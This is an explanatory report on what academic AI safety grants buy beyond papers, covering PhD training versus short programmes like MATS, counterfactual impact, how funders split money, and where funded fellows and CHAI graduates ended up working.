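# Training PhD Students and Gaining Legitimacy as Returns on Academic AI Safety Funding

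## What does a grant to a professor pay for besides papers?

Academic safety funding is money that foundations, governments and companies give to professors, their research groups or their PhD students for research on making AI systems safe. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025, recommended two grants of typical size and form. One was $885,000 over two years to the University of Texas at Austin for "AI safety research and field-building" under the philosopher Christian Tarsney and the computer scientist Brad Knox, according to Good Ventures, the foundation whose money Open Philanthropy mostly directs. The other was $562,128 over two years to Northeastern University for David Bau's work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a language model when it produces an answer.

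Field-building means enlarging the set of people and institutions that work on a subject, so the Austin grant was explicitly meant to produce more than papers. The Northeastern grant's only purpose was research. The money probably went on much the same things in both places. Neither announcement includes a budget, but grants of this kind mostly pay for people: living allowances (stipends) for PhD students, the tuition that an American university charges to the grant instead of to the student, and salaries for postdocs, who hold temporary research posts after finishing a doctorate. The rest covers computing, conference travel, the university's overheads and some of the professor's own time, often the summer months that a nine-month university salary leaves out. A few grants specify more explicitly whom they support. Open Philanthropy recommended $116,072 for a single postdoc, Sam Marks, in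 Bau's lab. It also recommended about $5.4 million over four years for postgraduate students, postdocs and visiting faculty in a new Oxford programme on the technical side of AI governance.

### How a research group works

A research group is usually one professor with five to fifteen junior people. The professor raises the money and sets the broad direction. Students and postdocs write the code, run the experiments and draft the papers. The professor typically meets each student every week or two, proposes topics or talks the student out of them, looks for flaws in results, rewrites drafts, and later writes the student's recommendation letters for jobs. A small committee of academics decides when the thesis is good enough.

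An American PhD in computer science commonly takes five or six years. Students often start straight after a bachelor's degree and spend much of the first two years on courses. In most of Europe a PhD takes three or four years, normally after a master's degree, and the student is often an employee. Over the course of the PhD, the supervisor is supposed to hand decisions over to the student. The supervisor provides a problem in the first year, but by the final year the student should be able to find one and tell whether it is worth a year's work. If this succeeds, the graduate is on the way to becoming a research lead, who can choose research questions, judge ideas and direct others rather than only carry out set tasks.

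The grant therefore pays once for a student's work, which produces both a paper and a more capable researcher. The drawback is that a good thesis problem is one a beginner can finish and publish, and it may not be the problem the funder most wants solved.

A two-year grant also covers well under half of an American doctorate, so a professor who admits a student on one is betting on getting another. After Bau's November 2022 award, Open Philanthropy (2024) recommended a further $1,095,017 over two years. Used in sequence, the two grants could support a student through most of a PhD.

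### From the dollar to safer AI

Besides papers, a funder might hope for trained people, academic legitimacy and scrutiny from peer reviewers. Each depends on a series of steps, one of which is the most likely to fail.

For a grant to benefit the field by training people, it has to create a student place or move an existing one to a safety subject. The student then has to learn to do research and take a safety role, meaning a job whose main task is AI safety research or managing it. The graduate also has to do better work than whoever would otherwise have held the post. The field is small, so even modest numbers matter. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) puts the technical workforce at about 600 full-time equivalents, up from about 300 in 2022, so thirty extra graduates would have enlarged it by 5%.

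The weak point in the case for funding PhD training is that graduates may not take safety roles. Any AI company will pay for what a student learns in an interpretability group, and Sullivan and Goetzel (2026), writing for the consultancy BCG, call US research universities the training ground for many of the PhD students who power private labs. Leakage is the share of trained people who go to work outside safety, including on making AI more capable. A funder can reduce it by backing students who already care about safety, but those students are also the most likely to have reached a safety role without the money.

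Academic legitimacy is acceptance by established researchers and institutions that a subject is worth posts, students, conference space and public money. A grant is supposed to build it through the reputation of a respected professor who takes up alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Colleagues read good papers on it, departments become willing to hire in it and public agencies to fund it, and the subject then attracts people and money that the original funder didn't have to supply. This could make legitimacy the most valuable return, but it is also the hardest to credit to any grant. A funded group's colleagues had other reasons to change their minds, since over the same years language models became far more capable and the companies that build them published safety research of their own.

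Peer review, in which independent experts assess a paper before a journal or conference accepts it, is supposed to remove errors. Professors and students submit their work because they need accepted papers for their careers. When reviewers object to thin evidence, the group fixes the claim or drops it, so the companies and governments that rely on the result are wrong less often. But machine learning researchers usually post a paper online before the reviews come back, so a company may have used or dismissed the result months before anyone objects. Reviewers who know machine learning well may also have little sense of whether an experiment bears on the dangers of more advanced systems. And since researchers can submit papers without a university post, only part of the benefit of peer review can be credited to a professor's grant.

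The main alternative is to fund a new nonprofit or company that does safety research outside a university. It pays salaries instead of stipends, has no courses to teach or theses to examine, and can move everyone to a different question within weeks. It can also start small and grow fast. According to Manifund (2026), a platform for AI safety grants, Timaeus started with $143,000 in August 2023 and later merged with Resolution, a new organisation that has since received $160 million. But a new organisation mostly draws on the existing supply of trained people, though its junior staff may learn on the job. This matters more if trained people are scarcer than money, and funders' remarks suggest they are. Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote that the organisation was surprised at how few excellent, ready-to-fund grants it had been missing, though he also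 blamed its shortage of grantmakers. In September 2026 the same funder, now called Coefficient Giving, wrote in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that there were more promising projects than people to work on them.

### What the grant causes

A grant's return is only what it adds beyond the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the grant. Suppose, as an invented example, that a funder spends $3 million on ten PhD students, and six of them take safety roles. If four of the ten would have found other money or another supervisor and reached safety roles anyway, the grant added two people. Comparing the ten with other PhD students in the same departments, of whom one in ten takes a safety role, would overstate the gain as five people, because the professors picked students who had already shown an interest in safety.

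The remaining three people in the gap are a selection effect, meaning a good outcome that comes from choosing able or committed people rather than from what the programme did for them. Each additional safety researcher cost $1.5 million, compared with the $500,000 you would get by simply counting graduates. Choosing well doesn't count as training, but it is still worth something to the funder, since weaker students would presumably have produced weaker papers.

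In real cases the size of the correction depends heavily on who else would have paid. For work closely related to Bau's, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced $9 million for his university, Northeastern, to build a platform on which researchers can examine the internal computations of large language models. Some students on the private grants might otherwise have found places on public ones. Or early private support may have helped build the group that made a bid of that size credible, in which case the private money achieved more than the papers it funded. The grant announcements are compatible with both possibilities.

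Public money has also become less dependable. Deng (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Scientists Scramble for Private Cash in Response to Fresh Funding Turbulence* that more researchers were shrinking their labs or looking for money outside government. One, at the University of Washington, had paused hiring a postdoc when funding for the position became uncertain. The article covers American science in general, not AI safety. Where AI safety researchers face the same uncertainty, a private grant is more likely to pay for a post that would otherwise have stayed empty, which raises the grant's counterfactual return.

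### How funders divide their money

Funders face a direct choice between professors and new organisations. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered roughly $40 million over five months for technical safety research. Applicants could ask for money to start an academic lab, whether they had a faculty post or were still looking for one, or to found a research organisation outside a university. Most grants were to be between $50,000 and $5 million. Open Philanthropy warned that new organisations would need more checks and face a higher bar, which may reflect the risks of building an institution from nothing more than the worth of professors. It also invited applications for faculty start-up money from people who thought they might go into industry instead.

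No published total seems to split AI safety funding between universities and other recipients. *Announcing Trace*, which introduces a database of $2.8 billion in AI safety funding, does not include this split, so the evidence has to come from individual funders.

The oldest useful list is from April 2022, when Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) named 24 recipients, 19 of them at universities or academic institutes. That round later totaled $16.6 million, according to Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022). Funding was more mixed around early 2025, when universities received about $13.0 million, or 44%, of the $29.6 million in a run of 25 grants that Open Philanthropy listed. The $29.6 million includes $1.65 million that Good Ventures lists for Scott Aaronson's work on AI safety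 and complexity theory at UT Austin.

That percentage overstates the share going to professors who do technical work. About $9.0 million of the university money went to two programmes, the one at Oxford and one at MIT on trends in AI and their impacts. Technical research in professors' groups, including the Austin grant to Tarsney and Knox, received about $3.9 million, or 13% of the whole. The two lists also don't clearly show a decline since 2022, because the earlier one came from a single call for technical projects and the later one includes policy advocacy and training. Single awards also change the shares a good deal. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* gives the example of $11 million over five years to CHAI, a centre at Berkeley, in 2021.

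In 2026 the largest sums have gone to organisations outside universities. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. It singled out $160 million for Resolution, more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. The Resolution grant is nearly ten times the whole 2022 round. Coefficient Giving is also looking for founders through Project Tailwind, which offers from $200,000 to more than $200 million, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). The hurry comes from a belief that AI powerful enough to transform society may arrive within a few years. On that view, it may arrive before someone who starts an American PhD in autumn 2026 finishes in 2031 or 2032.

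Funding that goes mainly to academics is much smaller, though some of it is growing. Schmidt Sciences, a foundation that concentrates on academic research, announced 27 projects in *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025), and Manifund expects it to give $20 million to AI safety in 2026. The thirteen funders in Manifund's table expect to give about $1.85 billion in total, with some double counting. Schmidt's 1% shows how little of the new money is mainly for academic research, though the universities' share could be higher because other funders on the list also support professors.

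Governments lean more towards universities. In *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced 60 awards from a £27 million fund that it runs with companies and foundations. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, and the projects it described belong to economists at Yale and MIT, physicists at Stanford and one nonprofit. According to AISI's *The Alignment Project*, a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, but the institute expects to run further academic grant programmes.

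In the United States, two federal agencies, DARPA and the NSF, run a programme called AI Forge for university-led research on interpretability, control and related subjects. Manifund puts the awards at about $1.5 million over one year. That is generous for a group's research, but its students need support for four or five years more. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, has funded students directly through a PhD fellowship, but it is not taking applications in autumn 2026 while it reassesses the programme.

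## What does a PhD teach that a short programme or a job does not?

A grant that pays for a PhD adds little training if the student could have learned the same things in three months or in a job, however good the graduate is. *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, by Gleave, Ortega and McGowan, is the best-known argument that a PhD is worth the time. The opinions in it are mostly those of Adam Gleave, who did his PhD at Berkeley and runs the safety nonprofit FAR.AI.

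Gleave thinks a PhD is good at training people to lead research, because students get years of practice at coming up with ideas and predicting which are worth testing. He thinks learning this takes around five years, and accepts that the case for a PhD looks weak if AI transforms the world sooner than that. He doesn't consider a PhD the best preparation for most safety roles. He advises people who want to become very good at running experiments to join a strong engineering team, where they will learn faster, and he thinks a PhD is of limited use in communications or operations.

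### Learning from a mentor's predictions

Testing one idea in machine learning can easily take six months, so people who learn only from their own finished experiments find out about twice a year whether an idea was good. An experienced mentor can often tell at once whether an idea is promising. A student who brings the mentor a new idea every week can get a weekly opinion without having to run most of the experiments.

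The mentor also explains their opinion, and the student tries to predict it next time. Gleave advises students to do this with as many good researchers as they can find, including other professors, postdocs and senior students, because each looks at a project differently. Eventually students find that their judgement differs from their supervisor's, which Gleave takes as a sign that they are becoming research leads.

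This depends on the mentor predicting well, since a student of a poor judge of ideas will quickly pick up the same mistakes. Gleave argues that professors in top departments have at least ten years of research experience and compare well with senior team leads in companies, but he concedes that a student surrounded by mediocre researchers learns much less. He gives no figures on how often experienced researchers predict correctly, so this part of his argument rests on his own experience.

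The alternatives to a PhD each tend to offer less mentoring or less freedom to choose research ideas. Independent researchers choose their own ideas but usually have no mentor. Gleave thinks most people need at least an hour of mentoring every other week, and few people who can teach judgement have that much time to spare. He makes a partial exception for interpretability work in which experiments give quick answers. Engineers in companies work with experienced people but often carry out someone else's plans. Many safety nonprofits also have a fixed agenda, and their staff may be too junior to mentor well.

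Gleave adds that most research leads in industry seem to have PhDs. This is weak evidence, because companies have long recruited research scientists from doctoral programmes, so their research leads would tend to have PhDs even if the PhD had taught them little.

Gleave says a PhD teaches students to predict whether a project will work, but he acknowledges that it does very little to teach them to judge whether the result would matter for safety. He expects students to learn this only if others in their department care about alignment, or through workshops and internships elsewhere. A funder who wants research leads in safety therefore has a reason to prefer groups where several people work on safety over a single student in an indifferent department.

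One commenter on the post, who has a PhD in cognitive psychology and neuroscience, guessed that developing and evaluating research programmes takes less than 1% of a PhD student's working time. But the mechanism Gleave describes doesn't need many hours, since a weekly one-hour meeting is about 2% of a 50-hour week.

### Poor supervisors, company training and credentials

*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, by someone who quit a German PhD in technical AI safety, gives a much bleaker picture of supervision. A student may get one meeting a week, with a supervisor who isn't an expert in the student's area, and learn only long afterwards whether a project succeeded. The author thinks companies and nonprofits typically offer a team to learn from and more contact with a manager.

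A weekly meeting is still more than Gleave's minimum, so the two accounts differ little on the hours and mainly on what the supervisor can do with them. A supervisor who knows the subject can stop a bad project before it begins. Without that knowledge, a supervisor can help with the writing and the statistics, but the student has to wait for the experiments to find out whether the idea was any good.

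The same essay agrees that a PhD builds research taste, the ability to come up with good ideas and recognise bad ones, because students can try their own ideas and see some fail. It warns against positions where a professor hires a student to carry out a specific grant-funded project, since the student loses the freedom that made the PhD attractive. The more precisely a grant specifies the work, the more the student's position resembles the engineering job that Gleave thinks teaches judgement badly. Broad support over several years probably trains people better, but gives safety funders less control over what they study.

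Another commenter on Gleave's post objected that many PhDs teach bad research habits. The commenter said some supervisors reward writing that sounds clever over writing that is clear, encourage possessiveness about ideas, or even create incentives for fraud, and that almost any other job would prepare someone better for research than working under such a supervisor. Gleave agreed that students should avoid these groups and should ask a professor's current students hard questions before accepting a place. But he thought even a PhD under a flawed supervisor teaches useful habits, such as comparing a new method with a simple baseline, repeating an experiment with different random seeds and reporting confidence intervals. He often finds these missing from the work of safety researchers with neither a PhD nor close mentoring.

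Gleave had also seen plenty of people with flawed supervisors become fine researchers, though he admitted that admissions committees may have picked people who would do well anywhere. His reply shows that a mediocre PhD can still be useful, but not that a PhD is needed, since a careful mentor could teach someone how to use baselines and random seeds in a few weeks.

Companies are the more serious competition. One commenter would bet that they will train many more alignment researchers than universities, and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic often hire people without PhDs. An OpenAI employee with no undergraduate degree reported direct mentoring from a manager, advice from other researchers and substantial time to explore ideas, but called the case unusual. Another commenter doubted that Google and DeepMind were set up to train researchers from scratch.

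Judging by numbers alone, junior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic may get no more of a senior researcher's time than students in a large university group. In a January 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Ryan Kidd, who helps run the MATS training programme for safety researchers, said that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling in size every year. He also said that some managers at OpenAI had 10 to 20 people reporting to them, and that one at Anthropic had 18.

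Companies pay for this training themselves, so a PhD grant adds more for someone who couldn't get a job on a good company team. Someone who would otherwise have joined such a team might have learned nearly as much there and started contributing sooner. One advantage of universities, according to *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD*, is that a student who cares about safety may take a place that would have gone to someone uninterested in it, whereas a safety organisation would have hired another safety researcher anyway.

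The essay also argues that employers in machine learning care little about degrees. The leaders of the interpretability teams at Google and Anthropic, for example, have no graduate degree. This is a good reason not to do a PhD for the certificate, but Gleave argues for the PhD because of the skills it teaches. Two very successful people, both of whom Kidd calls prodigies, are also weak evidence of how often others become research leads without a PhD. The degree itself matters more outside industry. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* points out that government agencies put more weight on credentials than small start-ups do, and that anyone hoping to run a university group needs a PhD. A funder who wants more safety professors therefore has no substitute for the PhD.

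### How much the teacher matters

Almost all of these arguments rest on personal experience. The best causal evidence that professors affect what becomes of their students comes from Nazi Germany. In 1933 the government began dismissing Jewish and politically unwelcome academics, and German universities lost about 18% of their mathematics professors within roughly a year. Göttingen and Berlin lost many of their leading mathematicians, while some departments lost nobody.

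Fabian Waldinger's *Quality Matters* (2010) used these dismissals to separate the effect of teaching from that of students' talent. Good students usually seek out good professors, so the success of a famous department's graduates may be a selection effect. The dismissals changed the quality of the professors for reasons unrelated to the students' ability. Waldinger compared the change in outcomes for PhD students in departments that lost professors with the change in departments that didn't.

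Waldinger measured the quality of a department's professors by how often other researchers cited their work. An increase of one standard deviation, roughly the step from an average department to one better than five in six departments, raised a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points. It also raised the student's chance of becoming a full professor by 10 points and of ever being cited by 16.

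The study covers mathematics in the 1920s and 1930s and measures whole departments, not individual supervisors. Everyone in it was a PhD student, so it can't show that a PhD teaches more than a job. It does support Gleave's view that where someone does a PhD matters enormously. For a funder, an average return per PhD student could therefore be badly misleading, because the same stipend buys much better training in some places than in others.

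*Mentorship and Protégé Success in STEM Fields* (Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi, 2020) looks at individual mentors, using records of nearly 40,000 scientists. It compares students whose mentors later won a major prize with students whose mentors had similar records but never won one. Students of the future prizewinners were two to four times as likely to win prizes themselves, enter the US National Academy of Sciences or reach the very top of their field. This evidence is weaker than Waldinger's, because the most perceptive students may have spotted the future prizewinners and chosen them as mentors. The study also found that students did best when they worked on their own topics and wrote only a small fraction of their papers with the mentor, which fits the worry about grants that tie a student to the professor's project.

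### MATS as a substitute

Short training programmes are mentored research placements that last weeks or months and are not part of a degree. MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) is one of the largest. Its next intake runs for 12 weeks from January 2027, mainly in Berkeley and London, with mentors from companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind and from nonprofits such as Redwood Research. According to MATS (2026), most participants work on their own project, which they define with their mentor in the first weeks. Mentors vary in how often they meet participants and how closely they direct them. A research manager also checks on progress and helps when a project gets stuck.

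MATS mentors each have fewer people to supervise than academics in most university groups. MATS's *Summer 2026* lists 120 participants and 100 mentors for that intake. But a MATS mentor usually has another full-time job, and the mentoring ends much sooner than PhD supervision.

About three-quarters of MATS participants stay on after the first 12 weeks for an extension of 6 to 12 months, in which MATS expects them to work much more independently. The usual stay is therefore 9 to 15 months, and the extension accounts for about 60% of the time participants spend in the programme.

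MATS's announced terms for January include a stipend of $6,400 a month and a computing budget of up to $8,000 a month, or $16,000 for technical work. One participant can receive up to $43,200 over the 12 weeks, or $67,200 on a technical project. The full cost is higher because MATS also covers housing, meals, travel, offices and research managers. A 12-month extension adds $92,160 in stipend alone.

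Short programmes also take up mentors' time. When MATS surveyed mentors from its winter 2023–24 programme, 95% said that taking another participant would have slowed their own projects. These mentors are often the research leads the field is short of. By contrast, a professor who takes up safety because of a grant may add mentoring time that the field didn't have before.

#### Selection and outcomes

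MATS accepted 15% of 429 applicants in winter 2023–24. For summer 2026, MATS (2026) reports about 2,200 applicants and 120 offers, or 5.5%. In *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, a 2024 MATS staff report, yams, Jones and colleagues attributed much of the programme's results to identifying able people, because the skills take years to develop and the main research phase then lasted only 10 weeks. They found it more reliable to choose applicants who were already 90% of the way to having those skills than to train even a fast learner from nothing.

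MATS reports that 75% of those who finished before 2026 now work in AI safety or security, but it gives no response rate or method. In January 2026, it had put the share at about 80%. The basis is clearer for a 2024 survey, in which 72 former participants replied, 46% of those MATS asked, and 78% of them worked on alignment. The true share among everyone asked could range from 36%, if none of the people who didn't reply worked on alignment, to 90%, if all of them did. It was probably well inside that range, but people who had left the field had less reason to answer.

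*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis of more than 600 people from nine programmes, also found that about 80% were still in AI safety, a result its author calls preliminary. The analysis used public profiles, so it depends less on who chose to answer a survey. But it has the same selection problem, because programmes that choose people for their commitment to safety should expect most of them to stay in the field.

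In winter 2023–24, participants rated their improvement at 1.9 points out of 10 for breadth of knowledge, 1.5 for technical depth and 1.35 for research taste. These are self-ratings with no comparison group, but the order fits Gleave's argument, since people can read widely in a few months but take longer to develop judgement.

In a 2025 survey of 123 former participants, MATS asked how the programme had helped them. The most common answer was increased research or technical skill, which 32 people named, while 30 named a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. These numbers are only a rough guide because participants chose whether to respond. Judging by these answers, MATS seems to help people partly by making their ability visible to employers, which is useful but doesn't teach them to lead research.

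#### Replacing a PhD or adding to one

Many MATS participants already have some doctoral training. In winter 2023–24, 28% held a PhD or were doing one, including 10% who had finished. By January 2026, according to The Cognitive Revolution, about 15% had a PhD, 20% had not yet completed a bachelor's degree and the median age was 27. For more than a quarter of the earlier group, MATS added to doctoral training, so the universities that trained them deserve some of the credit for its success.

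Some people do both a short programme and a PhD, in either order. MATS gives the example of Johannes Treutlein, who took part in 2022, then started a PhD at CHAI, the Berkeley centre, and has worked on alignment at Anthropic since 2024. Marius Hobbhahn did a PhD in machine learning before MATS and now runs Apollo Research, a safety organisation that he says would almost certainly not exist without the programme. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* recommends a PhD to people who leave MATS without firm plans, partly because safety jobs are so competitive.

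Most MATS participants in winter 2023–24 had no doctoral training, and MATS might have replaced a PhD for them. But when MATS asked that group what they would otherwise have done that winter, the most common answers were alignment research without a mentor (24%) and a technology job outside alignment (21%). Gleave thinks both are worse training for a research lead than a PhD. So MATS seems mostly to have replaced unsupervised work and ordinary jobs rather than PhDs, at least in the short run.

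Kidd says that MATS participants with more research experience do much better on average, and that staying at university through a PhD is a strong option for many people. If he is right, academic safety funding makes short programmes more productive by supplying better applicants. PhD students can also use a few months at MATS to learn which results would matter for safety, something Gleave says universities teach badly.

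### What safety employers lack

Employers' stated needs only partly fit Gleave's argument. For their 2024 report, yams and colleagues interviewed 31 senior researchers, funders and leaders of organisations, and sorted researchers into three types. Connectors start new lines of work from theoretical ideas, Iterators run experiments quickly and build on the results, and Amplifiers manage people and projects well.

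Safety teams in the large AI companies and organisations with fewer than 10 staff most wanted Iterators. Organisations with 10 to 30 staff most wanted Amplifiers. Few wanted Connectors, since a small organisation usually exists to pursue its founder's idea and has little need for a second founder. Academics valued Connectors more than other employers did, but they too mainly wanted Iterators.

The interviews show that few employers wanted someone to arrive with a new agenda, but employers may still need research leads. Connectors are one kind of research lead. An experienced Iterator who can plan a series of experiments and judge what to do next is another, and Amplifiers do part of the same job when they direct other people's research. The interviews don't show that employers had enough people who could judge ideas and supervise others.

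MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last three months of 2025 and concluded that a shortage of senior people who could mentor juniors was holding back growth, even at organisations that had money. Each senior researcher can supervise only a limited number of beginners, so organisations prefer people who need little supervision and turn away promising juniors they have no time to train. MATS describes these results as a synthesis of impressions, and it has an interest in reporting a shortage because it raises money to train researchers.

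Technical teams still most wanted to hire Iterators, but most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the routine experiments. Employers also expected to need fewer junior people for technical execution within two to five years, and more people with research taste and strategic judgement. If they are right, the skills a PhD is supposed to teach will become more valuable, and the engineering skills people learn faster in companies will become less valuable.

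Even so, the employers didn't treat a PhD as good evidence of those skills. They most trusted their own experience of working with a candidate, or the opinion of a safety researcher they knew. They gave little weight to ordinary academic references because, one said, "every professor says their students are brilliant". A student whose supervisor is unknown in the safety field may therefore learn to lead research and still struggle to convince an employer of it. This is a reason to favour grants to professors whom safety employers already trust, or grants that let students spend part of the PhD at a safety organisation.

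Some employers said that three-month projects are often too short to show whether someone can work independently or does well only under close supervision. A PhD supervisor has years to see the difference.

Trained research leads also need somewhere to work. Under a copy of the post by Gleave and colleagues, a commenter who identified as a research lead complained of poor options: large grants on narrow topics, organisations with a different agenda, low-paid academic posts, or small grants that took months to arrive and lasted a year. Funding has grown greatly since then, and Coefficient Giving is now looking for people to found organisations. That helps research leads who want to build a team, but those with an unusual agenda still have to find a funder who believes in it.

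## Where do funded PhD students go when they finish?

Even good training does little for AI safety if the graduate then leaves the field. Two groups of students have careers public enough for a rough check. One is the 2021 and 2022 winners of the Open Phil AI Fellowship, through which Open Philanthropy chose and supported PhD students in machine learning. The other is the former PhD students of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, where professors choose the students and private gifts fund most of the centre.

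The counts below date from December 2026. Someone holds a safety role if their employer or team exists to work on AI safety and they do or manage research. Professors form a separate group, though some of them would also meet that definition. Other AI work means a job that is plainly not about safety, such as one on driverless cars. People whose job descriptions could fit either category count as unclear. The evidence comes from personal pages, employers, CHAI's own lists and the press, and some of it is more than a year old.

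### The fellows of 2021 and 2022

Open Philanthropy received 397 applications for the 2021 class of its AI fellowship and set aside about $1 million over five years for the winners. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2021) gives the number of winners as four but profiles five. The next class had eleven fellows and about $1.84 million in funding, according to Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2022).

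| Fellow | Class | Latest known post | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam Gleave | 2022 | Chief executive of FAR.AI, a safety nonprofit | Safety role |
| Johannes Treutlein | 2022 | Alignment researcher at Anthropic | Safety role |
| Jared Quincy Davis | 2021 | Chief executive of Mithril, which supplies computing power for AI | Other AI work |
| Zhijing Jin | 2022 | Assistant professor, University of Toronto | Professor |
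| Jesse Mu | 2021 | Technical staff at Anthropic, no team given | Unclear |
| Collin Burns | 2021 | Formerly a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic | Unknown |
| Cassidy Laidlaw, Erik Jenner | 2022 | PhD students at CHAI, possibly out of date | Unknown |
| Meena Jagadeesan, Tan Zhi-Xuan | 2021 | None established | Unknown |
| Cynthia Chen, Daniel Kunin, Lauro Langosco, Maksym Andriushchenko, Qian Huang, Usman Anwar | 2022 | None established | Unknown |

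The table shows two people in safety roles, one in other AI work, one professor, one unclear case and eleven unknowns. "Unknown" means only that these sources don't list a current job. A fuller search would probably show where most of the eleven work, and several may well work on safety, so the table isn't a sound basis for percentages. Outcomes do vary, even among people one funder chose by the same criteria.

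Gleave's career is the sort of outcome a funder hopes for, because he now runs an organisation that employs other safety researchers. In a short biography published by Foresight Institute, he credits both CHAI and the fellowship. Jin may matter as much, because a professor can train students for decades. CHAI's *Our People* describes part of her research as AI safety in groups of interacting language models.

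Davis is the clearest case of leakage. According to the profile *Jared Quincy Davis*, he founded his company in 2022, a year after the award, and has raised more than $80 million for it. In *Introducing Foundry*, Davis (2024) wrote that the company's mission is to make the world's computing capacity available to everyone. Safety researchers need computing power, but people trying to make AI more capable buy far more of it.

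In April 2026, the US Commerce Department picked Burns for one of the most influential safety jobs in government, leading its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates the most advanced AI models. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the department reversed the decision while he was still completing the paperwork, and appointed Chris Fall instead. A count in the middle of that month would have shown one more safety role than a count at the end, and with groups this small, a single appointment can change the result noticeably.

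### Former CHAI students

CHAI is older than the fellowship classes above and has more people with settled careers. It lists 15 former PhD students among its alumni and one more, Scott Emmons, among its affiliates. Five others belong in this group. *Progress Report* (Russell, 2023) adds Andrea Bajcsy and Paria Rashidinejad. BAIR (2026), the Berkeley AI research lab that includes CHAI, adds Hanlin Zhu and Niklas Lauffer, who graduated this year. The fifth is Treutlein, whom CHAI still lists as a student although he has worked at Anthropic since 2024.

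| Present work | Number | People |
|---|---|---|
| Safety role | 7 | Adam Gleave (FAR.AI), Dan Hendrycks (Center for AI Safety), Daniel Filan (MATS), Lawrence Chan (METR), Rohin Shah (Google DeepMind), Sam Toyer (OpenAI), Johannes Treutlein (Anthropic) |
| Professor | 4 | Dorsa Sadigh (Stanford), Dylan Hadfield-Menell (MIT), Jaime Fernández Fisac (Princeton), Andrea Bajcsy (Carnegie Mellon) |
| Postdoc | 1 | Paria Rashidinejad (Berkeley) |
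| Other AI work | 1 | Thanard Kurutach (Cruise, a driverless-car company) |
| Unclear | 8 | Michael Dennis, Scott Emmons and Niklas Lauffer (Google DeepMind), Olivia Watkins and Hanlin Zhu (OpenAI), Smitha Milli (Meta), Thomas Krendl Gilbert (Hortus AI), Vael Gates (FAR.AI) |

A third of the 21 clearly hold safety roles, including Gleave and Hendrycks, who each direct a safety nonprofit. This is somewhat encouraging for funders who hope that PhDs produce research leads, though two directors out of 21 could easily reflect who came to Berkeley rather than what they learned there. Chan joined METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, while still working towards the degree, so a PhD place can add a safety researcher to the field before the student graduates.

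First jobs give a poor idea of where people end up. *CHAI Progress Report* (Russell, 2022) lists six students who finished between mid-2020 and the end of 2021, but one was a postdoc moving to a faculty post. Of the other five, Shah went to DeepMind, Hadfield-Menell to MIT and Kurutach to Cruise, while Gates and Gilbert took postdocs. A funder who recorded only first jobs would have counted Gates and Gilbert as academics, but Gates is now head of community at FAR.AI and Gilbert runs a company.

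The records also have gaps. CHAI's alumni list omits Bajcsy. Neither progress report includes Hendrycks or Milli, whose studies ended in 2022, perhaps because neither covers January to April of that year. People who lose touch with a research centre are presumably the most likely to be missing from its web page, so the true share in safety may be lower than a third.

### How much leakage is there?

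Five of the 21 graduates are at universities. Of the other 16, seven hold safety roles, one clearly doesn't, and it is unclear whether the remaining eight do. The share of these 16 working outside safety is therefore between 6% and 56%.

Their earlier research helps narrow that range. CHAI describes Emmons as interested in the theory and practice of alignment, and Lauffer's doctoral work focused on AI safety. Gates works for a safety organisation, though not mainly on research. Counting these three as inside safety and the other five as outside it gives leakage of about 38%. This is a best guess. A funder who defines safety broadly would put it lower, because Milli and Gilbert have both studied how AI systems can harm society.

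The rest of the Berkeley lab provides a comparison. BAIR profiled 37 PhD graduates in 2026, of whom 23 gave a next step. Eighteen (78%) were going only to companies or start-ups, four were staying in academia, and one had a job in each. None of the 23 named a safety organisation or a safety team.

Zhu and Lauffer are also in that class, so a fair comparison has to exclude them. Of the remaining 21 people, 16 were going to companies. Two of the 16 would count as going into safety under the same generous reading of past research. Lisa Dunlap, who studied how to audit generative models, was joining Anthropic, and Grace Luo, who studied how to interpret and control them, was going to an unnamed company. On that reading, about 88% of the graduates leaving for industry were going to work outside safety, compared with 38% for CHAI.

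The gap looks similar, at 33 to 38 percentage points, if people at universities stay in the count. Under the strict rule, 33% of former CHAI students work on safety, compared with none of the other graduates. Under the generous rule, the figures are 48% and 10%.

This comparison has an advantage over one with a national average because CHAI is part of the Berkeley lab, so both groups studied at the same university and could talk to the same recruiters. But the lab's graduates were reporting first jobs in a year when AI companies were hiring heavily, whereas some CHAI alumni finished as long ago as 2017 and have had time to change jobs. One lab's class in one year is also weak evidence about computer science departments with fewer connections to AI companies.

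### Safety work inside an AI company

Five of CHAI's eight unclear cases work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and Mu works at Anthropic. All three companies employ people to make models safer and people to make them more capable, often under the same job title. CHAI lists both Toyer and Watkins as members of technical staff at OpenAI, but only Toyer's entry mentions the model safety team. Shah's entry mentions a safety team at Google DeepMind, and the entries for Dennis and Emmons don't mention a team.

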